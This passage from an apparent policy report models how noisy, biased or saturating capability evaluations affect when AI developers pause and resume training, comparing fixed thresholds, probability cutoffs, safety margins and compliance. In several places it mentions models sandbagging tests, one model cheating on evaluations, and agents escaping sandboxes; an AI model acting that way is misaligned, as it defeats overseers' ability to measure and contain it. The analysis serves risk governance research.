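If the tests understate capability by one doubling (b = −1), only 8% of runs pause at month 14, and 54% pause at month 16. The rest pause at month 18 or later, except for the 1% of all runs that never pause because the safeguards are finished first. The average delay falls to 3.4 months.

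Sandbagging near the threshold could do more damage. Suppose scores, apart from random error, stop rising at 3.5 however capable the model becomes. Then 49% of runs never pause, and the rest pause only because random error pushes a score over the threshold. An evaluation suite with too few hard tasks could have the same effect if its scores level off.

Slow analysis adds to the lag even when the score is right. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it skips some models altogether. If the test at month 14 takes two weeks to produce a result while training continues, the pause begins at C = 4.5 rather than 4.3. Errors and delays let capability grow further in the fast run from the comparison of takeoff speeds. Missing the first test after the crossing there allows another 1.3 doublings before the next test, compared with 0.8 in the original run.

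### Testing more often

Monthly tests catch crossings sooner, but they also create more chances for random error to trigger a pause. How much they help depends on whether the error is drawn anew for each test. The next table compares independent errors with a single error that lasts the whole run, again with no bias and σ = 0.5.

| Tests | Errors | Pause starts early | Pause starts at month 16 or later |
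|---|---|---|---|
| Every two months | Independent | 20% | 21% |
| Every two months | One persistent error | 19% | 27% |
| Every month | Independent | 58% | 1% |
| Every month | One persistent error | 44% | 8% |

Most of the jump in early pauses comes from the new test at month 13, less than a week before the true crossing. With independent errors, 33% of runs pause at that test, while the share that pauses at month 12 or earlier rises only from 20% to 25%. Counting false positives alone therefore exaggerates the harm of frequent testing, so a modeller should also record how early each one is.

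Treating errors as persistent seems closer to how METR's evaluations work. Tasks that happen to suit a certain kind of model will suit it again next month. According to Bova and colleagues, METR's standard errors for o1 reflected how the results might have varied with a different selection of similar tasks. Running the same tasks again would not reduce that error. Luck also affects the six runs per task, and it changes each time. A simulation can include both kinds of error by drawing one at the start of each run and adding a smaller new one at every test. The developer would need different tasks, perhaps from a second evaluator, to reduce the persistent error.

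### A model of tests that run out

In the worked example, the tests are equally sensitive at every level of capability. Bova and colleagues model the case where sensitivity varies. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, y, and order the tests along it. The estimate, ŷ, is the most severe level that any test has detected. A test never detects a danger beyond the AI system's true level, y_t, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

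How well the tests cover each level is given by their sensitivity, r(y), a rate of detection per unit of danger. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some value ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to y_t.

The estimate stays as low as ŷ only if every test between ŷ and the true level fails. If the sensitivity is a constant, k, the average shortfall approaches 1/k, so doubling the sensitivity halves the shortfall. The chance that the tests have shown that the model crossed a threshold y* is 1 − e^(−k(y_t − y*)), which rises as the model moves further past the threshold.

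Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that grows by 1 per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, whose results correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weaker ones after 1.5. The weaker tests miss it in just under 10% of cases, close to the 8% that the formula gives (e^(−0.5 × 5)).

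They then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 beyond level 6, as if nobody had built tests for greater dangers. The better tests now miss the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker ones about 40%. Yet the weaker tests' average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it covers only the crossings that the tests eventually detect. A simulation that reported lag without missed crossings would make the drop in sensitivity look like an improvement. If the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

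Testing only for severe dangers doesn't solve the problem. When Bova and colleagues swapped the two levels of sensitivity, so that strong testing began at 6, the average lag grew by about one step. The estimate was also far too low before the threshold, which would give a developer little warning to start work on safeguards.

This model can replace the normal error in the worked example. With k = 2 per doubling and tests every two months, no run pauses early, 46% pause at month 14, 43% at month 16 and 9% at month 18, and 2% never pause. The value of k is illustrative. Bova and colleagues didn't fit their model to real evaluations because they found it too hard to infer the sensitivities from published results. They also say false positives are plausible in practice and suggest adding them as an extension. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason to do so.

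### Competition and investment in tests

Sensitive tests cost money, and Bova and colleagues simulate a developer that spends less on new ones as competition increases. The developer's estimate of danger is accurate for a while because the early tests also cover the next few levels of danger. Then the models become more dangerous than the tests can measure. In the simulation, the estimate is far too low just past the threshold, and the developer is very unlikely ever to detect the crossing. The years of accurate results make this worse if they persuade people that the dangers are well understood.

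Competition can also shorten the time between models and make the jumps between them larger. Each evaluation then has to assess a larger change, with fewer earlier results to show where danger is rising.

Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose where to put new tests. If they put them all just beyond the current estimate, their errors accumulate, because an estimate that is too low leads them to set the next tests too low as well. If they test only at the threshold, they can't see the trend towards it, and might cut funding because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on both. They add that a developer who starts late has to spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

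The assumption that investment falls comes from models of technology races, not from measurements of what companies spend. METR's expanded suite is a partial counterexample, although METR is a nonprofit and doesn't sell the models it tests. In a takeoff simulation, a modeller could make k depend on a testing budget that shrinks when a rival is close. Competition would then affect pauses partly through worse information, even if every developer kept its promises.

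### What a safety margin buys

A developer can allow for error by setting the trigger below the threshold. With a safety margin of one doubling, T is 3 instead of 4. If the tests understate capability by exactly one doubling, the margin cancels the bias. If the tests are unbiased, 93% of runs pause before true capability crosses the threshold.

Comparing these cases requires a measure of the harm from a late pause. One simple measure is exposure, which is the number of doublings by which the model exceeds the threshold, summed over the months until the safeguards are finished. A model that is two doublings over the threshold for three months adds 6 to the exposure. In the table, tests happen every two months and their errors are independent.

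| Margin | Bias | Pause starts early | Average delay | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 6.0 months | 2.4 |
| One doubling | None | 93% | 8.9 months | 0.1 |
| None | −1 doubling | 0.2% | 3.4 months | 6.6 |
| One doubling | −1 doubling | 20% | 6.0 months | 2.4 |

If the tests are unbiased, the margin adds 2.9 months of delay and removes 2.3 units of exposure, or about 1.3 months of delay per unit removed. If the tests understate capability, the delay is only about 0.6 months per unit, so the margin removes about twice as much exposure for each month of delay. This is also when the scores look most reassuring. The table supports Anthropic's doubts about how large a buffer should be, but having no margin is a poor choice if the tests are likely to understate capability.

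A margin also helps against sandbagging, because a model has to be quite capable to recognise a test, fail it convincingly and hide the reason. A trigger set below that level can fire while scores still reflect the model's real ability. In the example where scores stop rising at 3.5, a trigger at 3 would start a pause by month 14 in 99% of runs, almost the same result as with no ceiling on scores.

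In the worked example, pausing early adds little delay, because most of the waiting would have happened anyway. A pause that starts at month 12 lasts 8.0 months instead of 6.8, and the run never has to stop again. The half-speed run, however, needs no pause. Unbiased tests stop only 0.2% of such runs without a margin, but 25% with a margin of one doubling. The stopped runs pause for 2.8 months on average, with no gain in safety by this measure.

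Early pauses also do more harm if a developer or country can delay for only a limited time. In Gan's baseline, that time is better used at the start, so a false positive would do little harm. But if safety research is much more productive late in takeoff, as the AI Futures Project expects, an early false alarm could use up time that would have been more useful later.

False alarms can also make the next warning less effective. Bova and colleagues describe how staff facing a deadline might dismiss an early sign of danger as a false positive, then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. A simulation could represent this by giving the developer some chance of ignoring a trigger and raising it after each unnecessary pause. The best margin would then be smaller than the exposure figures suggest, and it would depend on how likely the developer thinks each kind of error is. A rule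 stated as a probability would have to include these estimates explicitly.

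## Should the trigger be a fixed line or a probability?

The developer in the worked example pauses if the score is 4.0 and continues if it is 3.9. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI companies for using cut-offs like this, which treat a model as dangerous on one side of a line and safe on the other. It argues for thresholds based on probabilities, as is standard in risk management. But a simulation of a fixed line also contains random numbers, so it's easy to confuse a rule about probabilities with a fixed rule whose outcome is uncertain.

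### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

People could mean at least four different things by a probabilistic trigger:

| What involves chance | Example | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| The test score | Pause if the score reaches 4, when scores contain random error | The modeller's ignorance of what the tests will show |
| The condition for pausing | Pause if the chance of danger exceeds 10% | The policy |
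| Obedience | The developer promised to pause but may not | The modeller's ignorance of what the developer will do |
| Deliberate randomness | A regulator tests on random dates | The policy |

To simulate the 10% rule, the program has to track true capability and, separately, what the developer believes about it. The program must compute that belief only from test scores and other evidence available at that point in the simulation. If it also uses true capability, the simulated developer will know things that no real developer could.

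Random test dates stop a company from timing a training run to finish just after an inspection, but they lengthen the average wait between a crossing and the next test. If tests come at random, on average once every two months, the average wait is two months, compared with one month on a regular two-month schedule, and about 14% of waits last more than four months. The case for randomising the pause itself is weaker, because chance would sometimes override a clear result.

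### A fixed line and a smooth curve

A modeller might leave out test scores and make the developer pause with a probability that rises smoothly with true capability. For a single test, this can be exactly equivalent to pausing when the score crosses a fixed line, even though it looks like a softer policy.

If the tests are unbiased and the developer sets the trigger at the capability threshold, C\*, the earlier formula for a noisy test gives the fixed line's chance of firing as

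Φ((C − C\*) / σ).

With σ = 0.5, a model half a doubling below the threshold has a 16% chance of triggering a pause. The chance is the same whether the program draws a score and compares it with the threshold of 4 or takes the 16% directly from the curve.

The two programs can give different results when there are several tests. Suppose the developer uses this model for a year without improving it and tests it every two months. The curve gives a new 16% chance of a pause at each test, so the chance of at least one pause is 1 − 0.84⁶, or 65%. The fixed line gives the same figure only if each test has an independent error. If the same tasks produce the same error every time, later tests repeat the first result and the chance stays at 16%. Monthly testing would raise the 65% to 87% but leave the 16% unchanged.

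The gap is smaller when capability is growing quickly. By month 14 of the worked example, 79% of runs have paused under the curve, compared with 73% under a fixed line with one persistent error. To represent persistent error without simulating scores, the program can draw each run's threshold once, from a normal distribution centred on 4. A test that always reads half a doubling too low has the same effect as a threshold of 4.5.

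### Moving a probability to another time step

Some events do have a new chance of happening each month. An incident might occur, or a government might abandon a pause. If the monthly probability is p, the probability over Δ months is

1 − (1 − p)^Δ,

because the event has to fail to happen in every part of the period. A 20% monthly chance becomes 74% over six months, whereas simple multiplication would give an impossible 120%. Over one week it becomes 5%. If a modeller changes a program from monthly to weekly steps but leaves the 20% in place, the chance per month rises to 62%, and the simulation will contain far too many pauses.

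*Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of disease models, uses the same conversion and lists its assumptions: the hazard is constant, events are independent, and earlier history doesn't matter. Persistent test errors violate the last two. The conversion also doesn't apply to tests on a fixed schedule, because their chance of firing is per test rather than per month. A program with weekly steps should keep that chance unchanged and run the test only in weeks when one is due.

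Long steps cause a further problem if a run can make more than one move within a step, such as pausing and then resuming. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, warn that the exact formulas can become extremely complicated in models with four or more states. A takeoff simulation easily has four: training, paused, resumed and catastrophe. The easiest remedy is to keep the step short enough that two moves in one step are very unlikely.

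### Where a 10% cutoff comes from

Let q be the probability that the model is past the threshold. A needless pause costs F, and a missed danger costs D. If the developer pauses, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − q)F. If it continues, the expected cost is qD. Pausing is cheaper when

q > F / (F + D).

If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 9, the cutoff is 1/10, or 10%. D, the harm from a missed danger, should include only the harm beyond what a pause would cause, because pausing does some harm even when the danger is real.

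Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Setting B = 9 and H = 1 gives 10% again.

The formula can also be used to work out the relative harm of the two errors from a chosen threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* interprets a 5% treatment threshold as a judgement that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, someone who proposes pausing at a 1% chance of danger implicitly judges a missed danger to be 99 times worse than a needless pause.

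Djulbegovic and colleagues say the model is for decisions made when no further diagnostic information is available, but an AI developer can usually test again. Suppose a missed danger does 9 units of harm over six months, the harm builds up evenly, and another reliable test is due in two months. Waiting for that test risks only 3 units of harm, so the cutoff rises to 25%. The higher cutoff isn't justified if the next test will repeat the last one's error.

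Their main warning is against counting the same danger twice. Suppose one crossing in twenty leads to catastrophe, and a catastrophe is 180 times as bad as a needless pause. A missed crossing is then, on average, 9 times as bad as a needless pause, so the developer should pause at a 10% chance of a crossing, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. That 10% cutoff already accounts for the one-in-twenty risk. If the modeller compares it with the chance of catastrophe, the developer will never pause, because even a certain crossing carries only a 5% chance of catastrophe.

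When the outcome defines the disease, Djulbegovic and colleagues use a different threshold, which is the harm of the treatment divided by the fraction of the risk it removes. By this rule, an AI pause that does as much harm as a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and halves the risk is worthwhile only if the risk without it exceeds 1%. This threshold suits simulations like Gan's, in which a paused company still runs a model that could escape control.

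A rule about the chance of catastrophe must also specify the period it covers. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, while British nuclear regulators count risk per plant per year. The 1% a month that the AI Futures Project suggests as an example is about 11% a year. The total risk also depends on how many dangers have their own limit. If a developer applies a 10% limit separately to three independent dangers, the chance of at least one occurring can reach 27%.

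The costs are the weakest part of the calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. It mentions an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. A modeller could similarly run several cutoffs under many cost ratios and look for one that rarely does very badly.

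### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

A developer can pause once it can no longer show that a model is safe, rather than waiting for evidence that the model is dangerous. In a simulation, the pause then begins when the upper confidence bound on capability reaches the threshold. This bound is the highest capability reasonably consistent with the score.

For a one-sided 95% bound, the developer adds 1.645σ to the score. With σ = 0.5, this adds 0.82 doublings, so the rule triggers a pause at a measured score of 3.18 instead of 4. If the developer has no evidence besides the score, the rule is equivalent to pausing at a 5% chance of danger, which implies a cost ratio of 19 to 1. The table compares this rule with two others in the worked example, using tests every two months with independent, unbiased errors. Exposure has the same meaning as in the comparison of safety margins.

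| Rule | Fires at a score of | Implied cost of a missed danger | Pause starts early | Average delay | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches the threshold | 4.00 | Same as a needless pause | 20% | 6.0 months | 2.4 |
| Chance of danger exceeds 10% | 3.36 | 9 times as much | 72% | 7.8 months | 0.6 |
| 95% bound reaches the threshold | 3.18 | 19 times as much | 85% | 8.3 months | 0.3 |

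All three rules are fixed lines on the score, and the second and third include a safety margin. The difference appears when the quality of the tests changes. The 95% rule would fire at 2.52 if σ rose to 0.9, about the value for Claude Opus 4.6, and at 3.59 if better tests cut σ to 0.25. A developer under this rule can therefore delay the pause by improving its tests, although it could also try to do so by overstating their precision.

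Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, makes a related argument about "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous capability that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes them might still lack the capability in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so he suggests the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. In a simulation, the upper bound has no limit once a model has passed every test, so the trigger fires whatever the threshold is.

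AI companies have already reasoned this way. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned the same way in its August 2026 statement about Astra.

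Only the Astra case slowed development. Anthropic and OpenAI had safeguards ready when they released the two earlier models, so a simulation should let the trigger fire in such cases without stopping progress. "Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so the modeller should try several bounds. The trigger would fire at 3.36 with a 90% bound and at 2.84 with a 99% bound.

The 95% rule works well when scores stop rising. In the earlier example where scores level off at 3.5, about half of runs never pause under the ordinary line, compared with only about 0.3% under the 95% rule. However, a model that knew about the rule might aim for lower scores, and the rule doesn't correct for a bias that the developer doesn't know about. When capability is exactly at the threshold, an unbiased test triggers the rule 95% of the time, but a test that understates capability by one doubling triggers it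 only 36% of the time.

### What probabilities can use and fixed lines can't

A probability can combine a score with other evidence. Suppose a forecast based on past progress puts capability at month 14 at 4.3, with a standard error of 0.5, but the test gives 3.3. Based on the score alone, the chance that the model is past the threshold is 8%. If the forecast and the test have independent errors, averaging them gives 3.8 with a standard error of 0.35, and the chance rises to 29%. A 10% rule would then start a pause, though the score alone would not have.

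Incidents can also change the probability. Suppose the tests leave a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and an agent running on it then escapes from its sandbox. If the developer judges such an escape to be four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the chance of danger rises to 17%. A single rule can therefore respond to both test results and incidents, which would otherwise need separate triggers.

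Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this kind of calculation. Each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of the malicious code a model writes, and the links show how one quantity affects the probability of another. Researchers can fill in the probabilities from tests, attack data and expert opinion, then update the network when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, but leave it to others to build and validate a network that could support a threshold.

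*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method, applies it to cyberattacks, and argues that capability tests miss factors such as how attackers behave and which targets they choose. The same model could be much more dangerous in a month when many attackers have access to it than in a month when few do, but a fixed line on capability would trigger a pause in both months or in neither.

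These advantages depend on good risk estimates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider the difficulty of producing them the main argument against basing decisions directly on risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest largely on models and expert judgement. A company that has to pause above a certain risk also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to excuse a high estimate afterwards, but it increases the pressure to keep the estimate low.

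A company may not need to put much pressure on assessors to avoid a pause. Suppose a rule averages the estimates of five assessors and pauses development above 10%. If four say 12% and the company persuades the fifth to say 1%, the average is 9.8% and development continues. Using the median would prevent this unless the company persuaded three of them. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps towards harm, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result, but the estimates are multiplied together, so small biases compound. If five assessors each estimate one step and each lowers their estimate by a fifth, the final probability falls by about two thirds.

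### Why fixed lines are easier to enforce

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. A fixed line on a published score comes close to this, because evaluators who agree on a model's score will also agree on whether it crossed the line.

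The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about limits on computing power. An official who takes a bribe to ignore such a limit is fairly easy to catch, because it is clear whether the company met it. But nobody can prove that a risk assessor's judgement was biased. A government could also use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with a limit that applies equally to everyone.

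A company can still bargain over how to calculate the score, such as whether to count a success achieved by cheating. Many existing lines are also vague. Jackson and colleagues complain that companies rely on words like "meaningful" and "significant", which leave room for argument about nearly any result. Magic's policy is an exception, since it refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested drawing the line where productivity on key cyber tasks doubled, but OpenAI later dropped it.

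Companies don't use explicit probability rules either. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give the probability it would accept. A simulation with a capability threshold is therefore closer to what companies have promised than one with a 10% rule, which tests a proposal.

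Koessler and colleagues recommend using both a fixed line and a probability. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate the capability at which a model would exceed it, and rely mainly on that capability threshold. Suppose the monthly risk is 0.1% at C = 0 and doubles with every point of C. A limit of 1% a month would put the threshold at C = 3.3. If the risk were half as large, the threshold would be 4.3. A twofold error in the risk estimate therefore moves the threshold by one doubling of task length. But because the threshold is fixed in advance, the company can't reopen the question each time it gets an unwelcome score.

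This also seems the most sensible starting point for a simulation. The modeller can use the fixed line to start a pause and the probability to trigger lesser measures. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that crossing a risk threshold could require extra evaluations or a report to the board. In the worked example, the developer might switch from testing every two months to every week once the chance of danger reaches 10%, but still pause only after a score of 4.

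Either kind of rule should be based on the total danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn about rules based only on the additional risk compared with an earlier or rival model, because the total can rise gradually without being noticed. If the developer in the worked example paused only when a model was more than one doubling ahead of its predecessor from two months before, even perfect tests would not trigger a pause until month 22, when C would be 8.0, twice the threshold value.

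### Developers who may not obey

A developer can carry on after a trigger fires. Eight of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 25% or less for their commitment to halt development when safeguards are inadequate. xAI, for example, says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A modeller who thinks some of these commitments are weak can give each developer a probability of pausing when its trigger fires.

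The probability that the developer obeys should be separate from the trigger and the switch. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a 70% chance of obeying, and the tests are perfect. The average delay is then 70% of 6.8 months, or 4.8 months. Each run should still draw at random whether the developer obeys. The next table shows the error from giving every run a 4.8-month pause instead, if the monthly risk doubles with every point of C.

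| | C at month 20 | C reaches 10 at month | Monthly risk at month 20, compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer obeys (70% of runs) | 4.0 | 32.1 | 1.0 times |
| Developer ignores the trigger (30%) | 6.9 | 25.3 | 7.6 times |
| Average over both groups | 4.9 | 30.1 | 3.0 times |
| Every run pauses for 4.8 months | 4.8 | 30.1 | 1.7 times |

Applying the average delay to every run gives the right average date but a badly wrong estimate of the risk. Most of the danger comes from the runs in which nobody paused, and this shortcut replaces them with runs that paused for a while. It also gives wrong answers about deadlines. For example, the chance of reaching C = 10 by month 28 is 30%, but with the average delay it appears to be zero. The same errors occur when only some runs cross the threshold before their safeguards are ready, even if every developer obeys. The program should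 calculate the result of each run before averaging.

A developer that obeys one threshold may also be more likely to obey the next. In the version with two thresholds, a separate 70% draw at each means only 49% of developers obey both. If some companies are more trustworthy than others, the program should draw once per run, so that 70% obey both.

A developer might instead begin a pause and lose patience. If it has a 5% chance of giving up each month, it abandons 29% of 6.8-month pauses and 44% of the 11.2-month pauses that the fast run requires. Developers then break their promises most often when takeoff is fast and the safeguards are furthest behind. A modeller can publish separate results for developers who obey and those who don't, so that readers who doubt the 70% can apply their own number.

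## When does development resume, and how much of the lost time does it regain?

A developer that pauses when its trigger fires and doesn't give up on the pause early still needs a rule for ending it. In the worked example, development has always resumed when the safeguard stock reached 20, and the developer could measure that stock perfectly. Other conditions for resuming would require the simulation to track different things. New chips keep arriving during a pause, so the developer may be able to progress faster after it resumes and regain some of the lost time.

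### Four conditions for restarting

| Development resumes when | What the simulation must track | Can the pause last for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| A set time has passed | The date the pause began | No |
| The safeguard stock is complete | Work done, work required and the rate of work | Yes, if work stalls or the requirement keeps growing |
| Measured risk is below a limit | The risk after a restart, and the error in measuring it | Yes, if safety research can't lower the risk far enough |
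| An outside body gives permission | What that body knows, how often it decides and what else influences it | Yes, if it never agrees |

Resuming after a set time is the easiest condition to program and the only one that guarantees the pause will end, but the safeguards may not be ready by then. A six-month pause ends at month 19.2 in the worked example, with 96% of the protective work done, and at month 14.8 in the fast run, with only 74% done.

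If the pause lasts until the safeguard stock is complete, its length depends on how fast the developer builds safeguards. A paused developer could move staff and chips from capability research to this work. If that doubles the pace to 2 units a month, the missing 6.8 units take 3.4 months, development resumes at month 16.6, and C reaches 10 at month 28.7 instead of 32.1. The doubling is illustrative, but it is similar to a figure in Gan's scenario, where a company that moves all its capability compute into safety research learns 2.16 times as fast as usual.

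The amount of work can also grow, as it did when OpenAI attacked its own defences in September. Suppose every finished unit of safeguard work uncovers another half unit. At the normal pace, the missing 6.8 units then take 13.6 months. If every finished unit uncovers another full unit, the pause never ends.

A limit on measured risk makes the pause longest when safety research is least productive, which is also when waiting achieves least. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead weighs the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone against the deaths from disease and old age in the meantime. A short wait is best in his model if safety work progresses fast. Launching sooner is usually also best if safety work progresses very slowly, because waiting gains little. The longest waits come in between. If the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost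 nothing, it is best never to launch. His rule would sometimes restart development while it was still very dangerous, partly because the analysis counts only the interests of people alive today.

An outside body may decide whether to let development resume for reasons unrelated to safeguards. For example, the government could relax the AI Futures Project's risk limit if China speeds up, so a pause could end without any change inside the company. The simplest way to simulate an outside decision is a monthly chance of approval, perhaps one that rises with the safeguard stock. With a constant 10% chance, the average wait is ten months, but 28% of pauses last more than a year. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that one of Bostrom's concerns is that a pause might become a permanent renunciation of superintelligence.

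If some runs never resume, the average delay is infinite, so a modeller should report the median delay and the share of runs still paused when the simulation stops. Leaving those runs out would understate the delay the rule causes.

An endless pause isn't necessarily safe either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that, for technology in general, halting development makes catastrophe certain eventually if the technology already in use carries a constant risk. In Gan's scenario, the first model has a hazard of 0.00235 a month. If the company kept using that model and learned nothing, the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% after about 25 years. If it continued safety research at the usual rate, the hazard would keep shrinking, and the total risk over an endless pause would be only 2.7%.

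### Separate levels for stopping and restarting

Suppose a developer stops when its measured risk rises above 1% a month and restarts when the measurement falls below 1%. If the true risk is exactly 1%, random error alone determines whether each reading is above or below the threshold. With monthly readings and independent errors, half of the readings reverse the previous decision, so development stops or restarts about six times a year. With weekly readings, this rises to about 26 times a year.

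Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at a slightly lower temperature than they switch it off, a gap engineers call hysteresis. In the example, the developer could stop when the measured risk reaches 1% and restart only when it falls to 0.5%. If the readings have a standard deviation of half a doubling, like the capability tests in the worked example, a true risk of 1% gives a reading below 0.5% only 2.3% of the time. With this gap, development stops or starts about once every two years. The gap also lengthens the pause, because the developer has to halve the risk again before restarting. In Gan's scenario, that takes 3.7 months if all the capability compute goes to safety research.

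In that scenario, an on/off switch needs separate stop and restart levels even if every measurement is perfect. Half of the hazard comes from training stronger models, so halting at the stop level immediately halves a company's hazard. A rule with only one level would then restart development at once, which would double the hazard and cause another halt. The restart level must therefore be below half the stop level, or the assessors must estimate what the risk would be after a restart. The forward-looking assessments that the AI Futures Project proposes could provide that estimate.

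In the worked example, true capability doesn't fall during a pause, so the gap belongs in the safeguard stock. The modeller could replace line 3 of the program with these two rules:

```
if running, C ≥ 4 and measured S < 20:   m = 0
if paused and measured S ≥ 22:           m = 1
```

If neither rule applies, m keeps its previous value. With perfect measurements and normal safeguard work, development would resume at month 22 instead of month 20. In exchange for this delay, a slightly low reading would not force another pause.

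### Errors in clearing the safeguards

A developer whose safeguards fail a test will probably fix something and try again, and each attempt gives inadequate safeguards another chance to pass by luck. If a test passes inadequate safeguards 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that they pass at least once in 12 tries is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

In the worked example, monthly tests from month 14 to month 19 give six chances for a wrong pass before the safeguards are ready, so 26% of runs restart too early. Weekly tests give about 29, and 77% of runs restart too early. A run that wrongly passes at month 15 reaches C = 10 at month 27.1, five months sooner than it should.

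A constant 5% chance of a wrong pass is a simplification. Safeguards that are almost finished should pass more easily than ones that are barely started, so wrong passes should become more common, and less harmful, towards the end of the pause. The errors may also not be independent. If they come from a blind spot that lasts for the whole run, a wrong pass will usually happen on the first attempt if it happens at all, so the overall chance of one stays near 5% however often the developer repeats the test.

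Keeping the total chance of a wrong pass in 12 independent tries at 5% would require an error rate of no more than 0.43% per test. Requiring two passes in a row is probably easier than making each test that accurate. With the original 5% error rate, inadequate safeguards then have a 2.6% chance of meeting the requirement in 12 tries. But good safeguards also sometimes fail. If they pass each test 80% of the time, a single pass takes 1.25 tests on average and two in a row take 2.8, so the requirement adds about a month and a half to the pause when tests are monthly.

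OpenAI's August restart was soon followed by another escape and may have been a wrong clearance of this kind. A simulation should track the true safeguard stock after a restart, so that a wrongly cleared developer continues to run the extra risk.

### How long a pause must be

The requirement of 20 units in the worked example is arbitrary. Gan derives the required amount of protective work from a ceiling on hazard, then calculates the shortest pause that meets this requirement. In this calculation, the company moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause. It then resumes its original development path where it stopped, at the original pace and with the usual 5% of compute for safety.

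Let λ be the hazard at some later point on the original path, and let m now stand for the safety knowledge that the company gains in each month of the pause. After a pause of δ months, the company reaches that point with mδ extra units of knowledge, so the hazard there is λe^(−mδ). This is no higher than the ceiling, c, if

δ ≥ ln(λ/c) / m.

The condition has to hold at every later point, so the most dangerous one determines the length of the pause. In the main scenario, that is the end of takeoff, when the hazard at full speed is 1.20 a month, about 24 times the ceiling of 0.0492. The company needs ln 24.3 = 3.19 extra units of knowledge and gains 0.186 a month, so the pause must last 17.2 months. The deadline allows only 12. (The least total learning time in the earlier comparison with fixed delays was also 17.2 months, but this is a coincidence. That figure allowed learning to continue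 throughout takeoff, with all the computing power in safety research.)

If knowledge goes out of date, the company has to learn more at the start to have enough left at the end. The formula becomes ln(λ/c) / (mR), where R is the share of knowledge still useful at the dangerous point. In Gan's case where half the knowledge fades and the productivity of safety research triples, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. The higher productivity doesn't shorten this pause, because the pause happens before productivity rises.

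The next table gives the shortest sufficient pause at the start of takeoff for several ceilings. The last three figures in the middle column come from putting looser ceilings into the formula, and the others are published results.

| Ceiling per month | Main scenario | Productivity triples, half the knowledge fades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 17.2 months | 35.5 months |
| 0.15 | 11.2 months | 23.5 months |
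| 0.30 | 7.4 months | 16.0 months |
| 0.50 | 4.7 months | 10.5 months |

A twelve-month pause is sufficient if the hazard ceiling is loosened to 0.15, but that level means a 14% chance of catastrophe in a single month, which few governments would knowingly accept.

Gan also proves that, if only total risk matters, the best pause from a given start date is either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows. The best pause may therefore be longer than the shortest sufficient one. Knowledge gained early in the pause makes the rest of the wait safer, so if a medium-length pause is worth taking, extending it is at least as good. This result ignores what customers lose from the pause and again assumes that the company returns to its original pace.

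### Compute overhang

A company that restarts with more chips than it had before the pause may progress faster than it did originally. Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and speeds up progress afterwards. The company can use the extra chips to serve customers during the pause and switch them to research when it ends.

In the worked example, a company whose computing power doubles every six months has 2.2 times as much after a 6.8-month pause. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the company then progresses 1.48 times as fast at each level of capability as it would have without the pause. Going from C = 4 to C = 10 takes 8.2 months instead of 12.1, so the run reaches C = 10 at month 28.2. The company regains 3.9 of the 6.8 months it lost.

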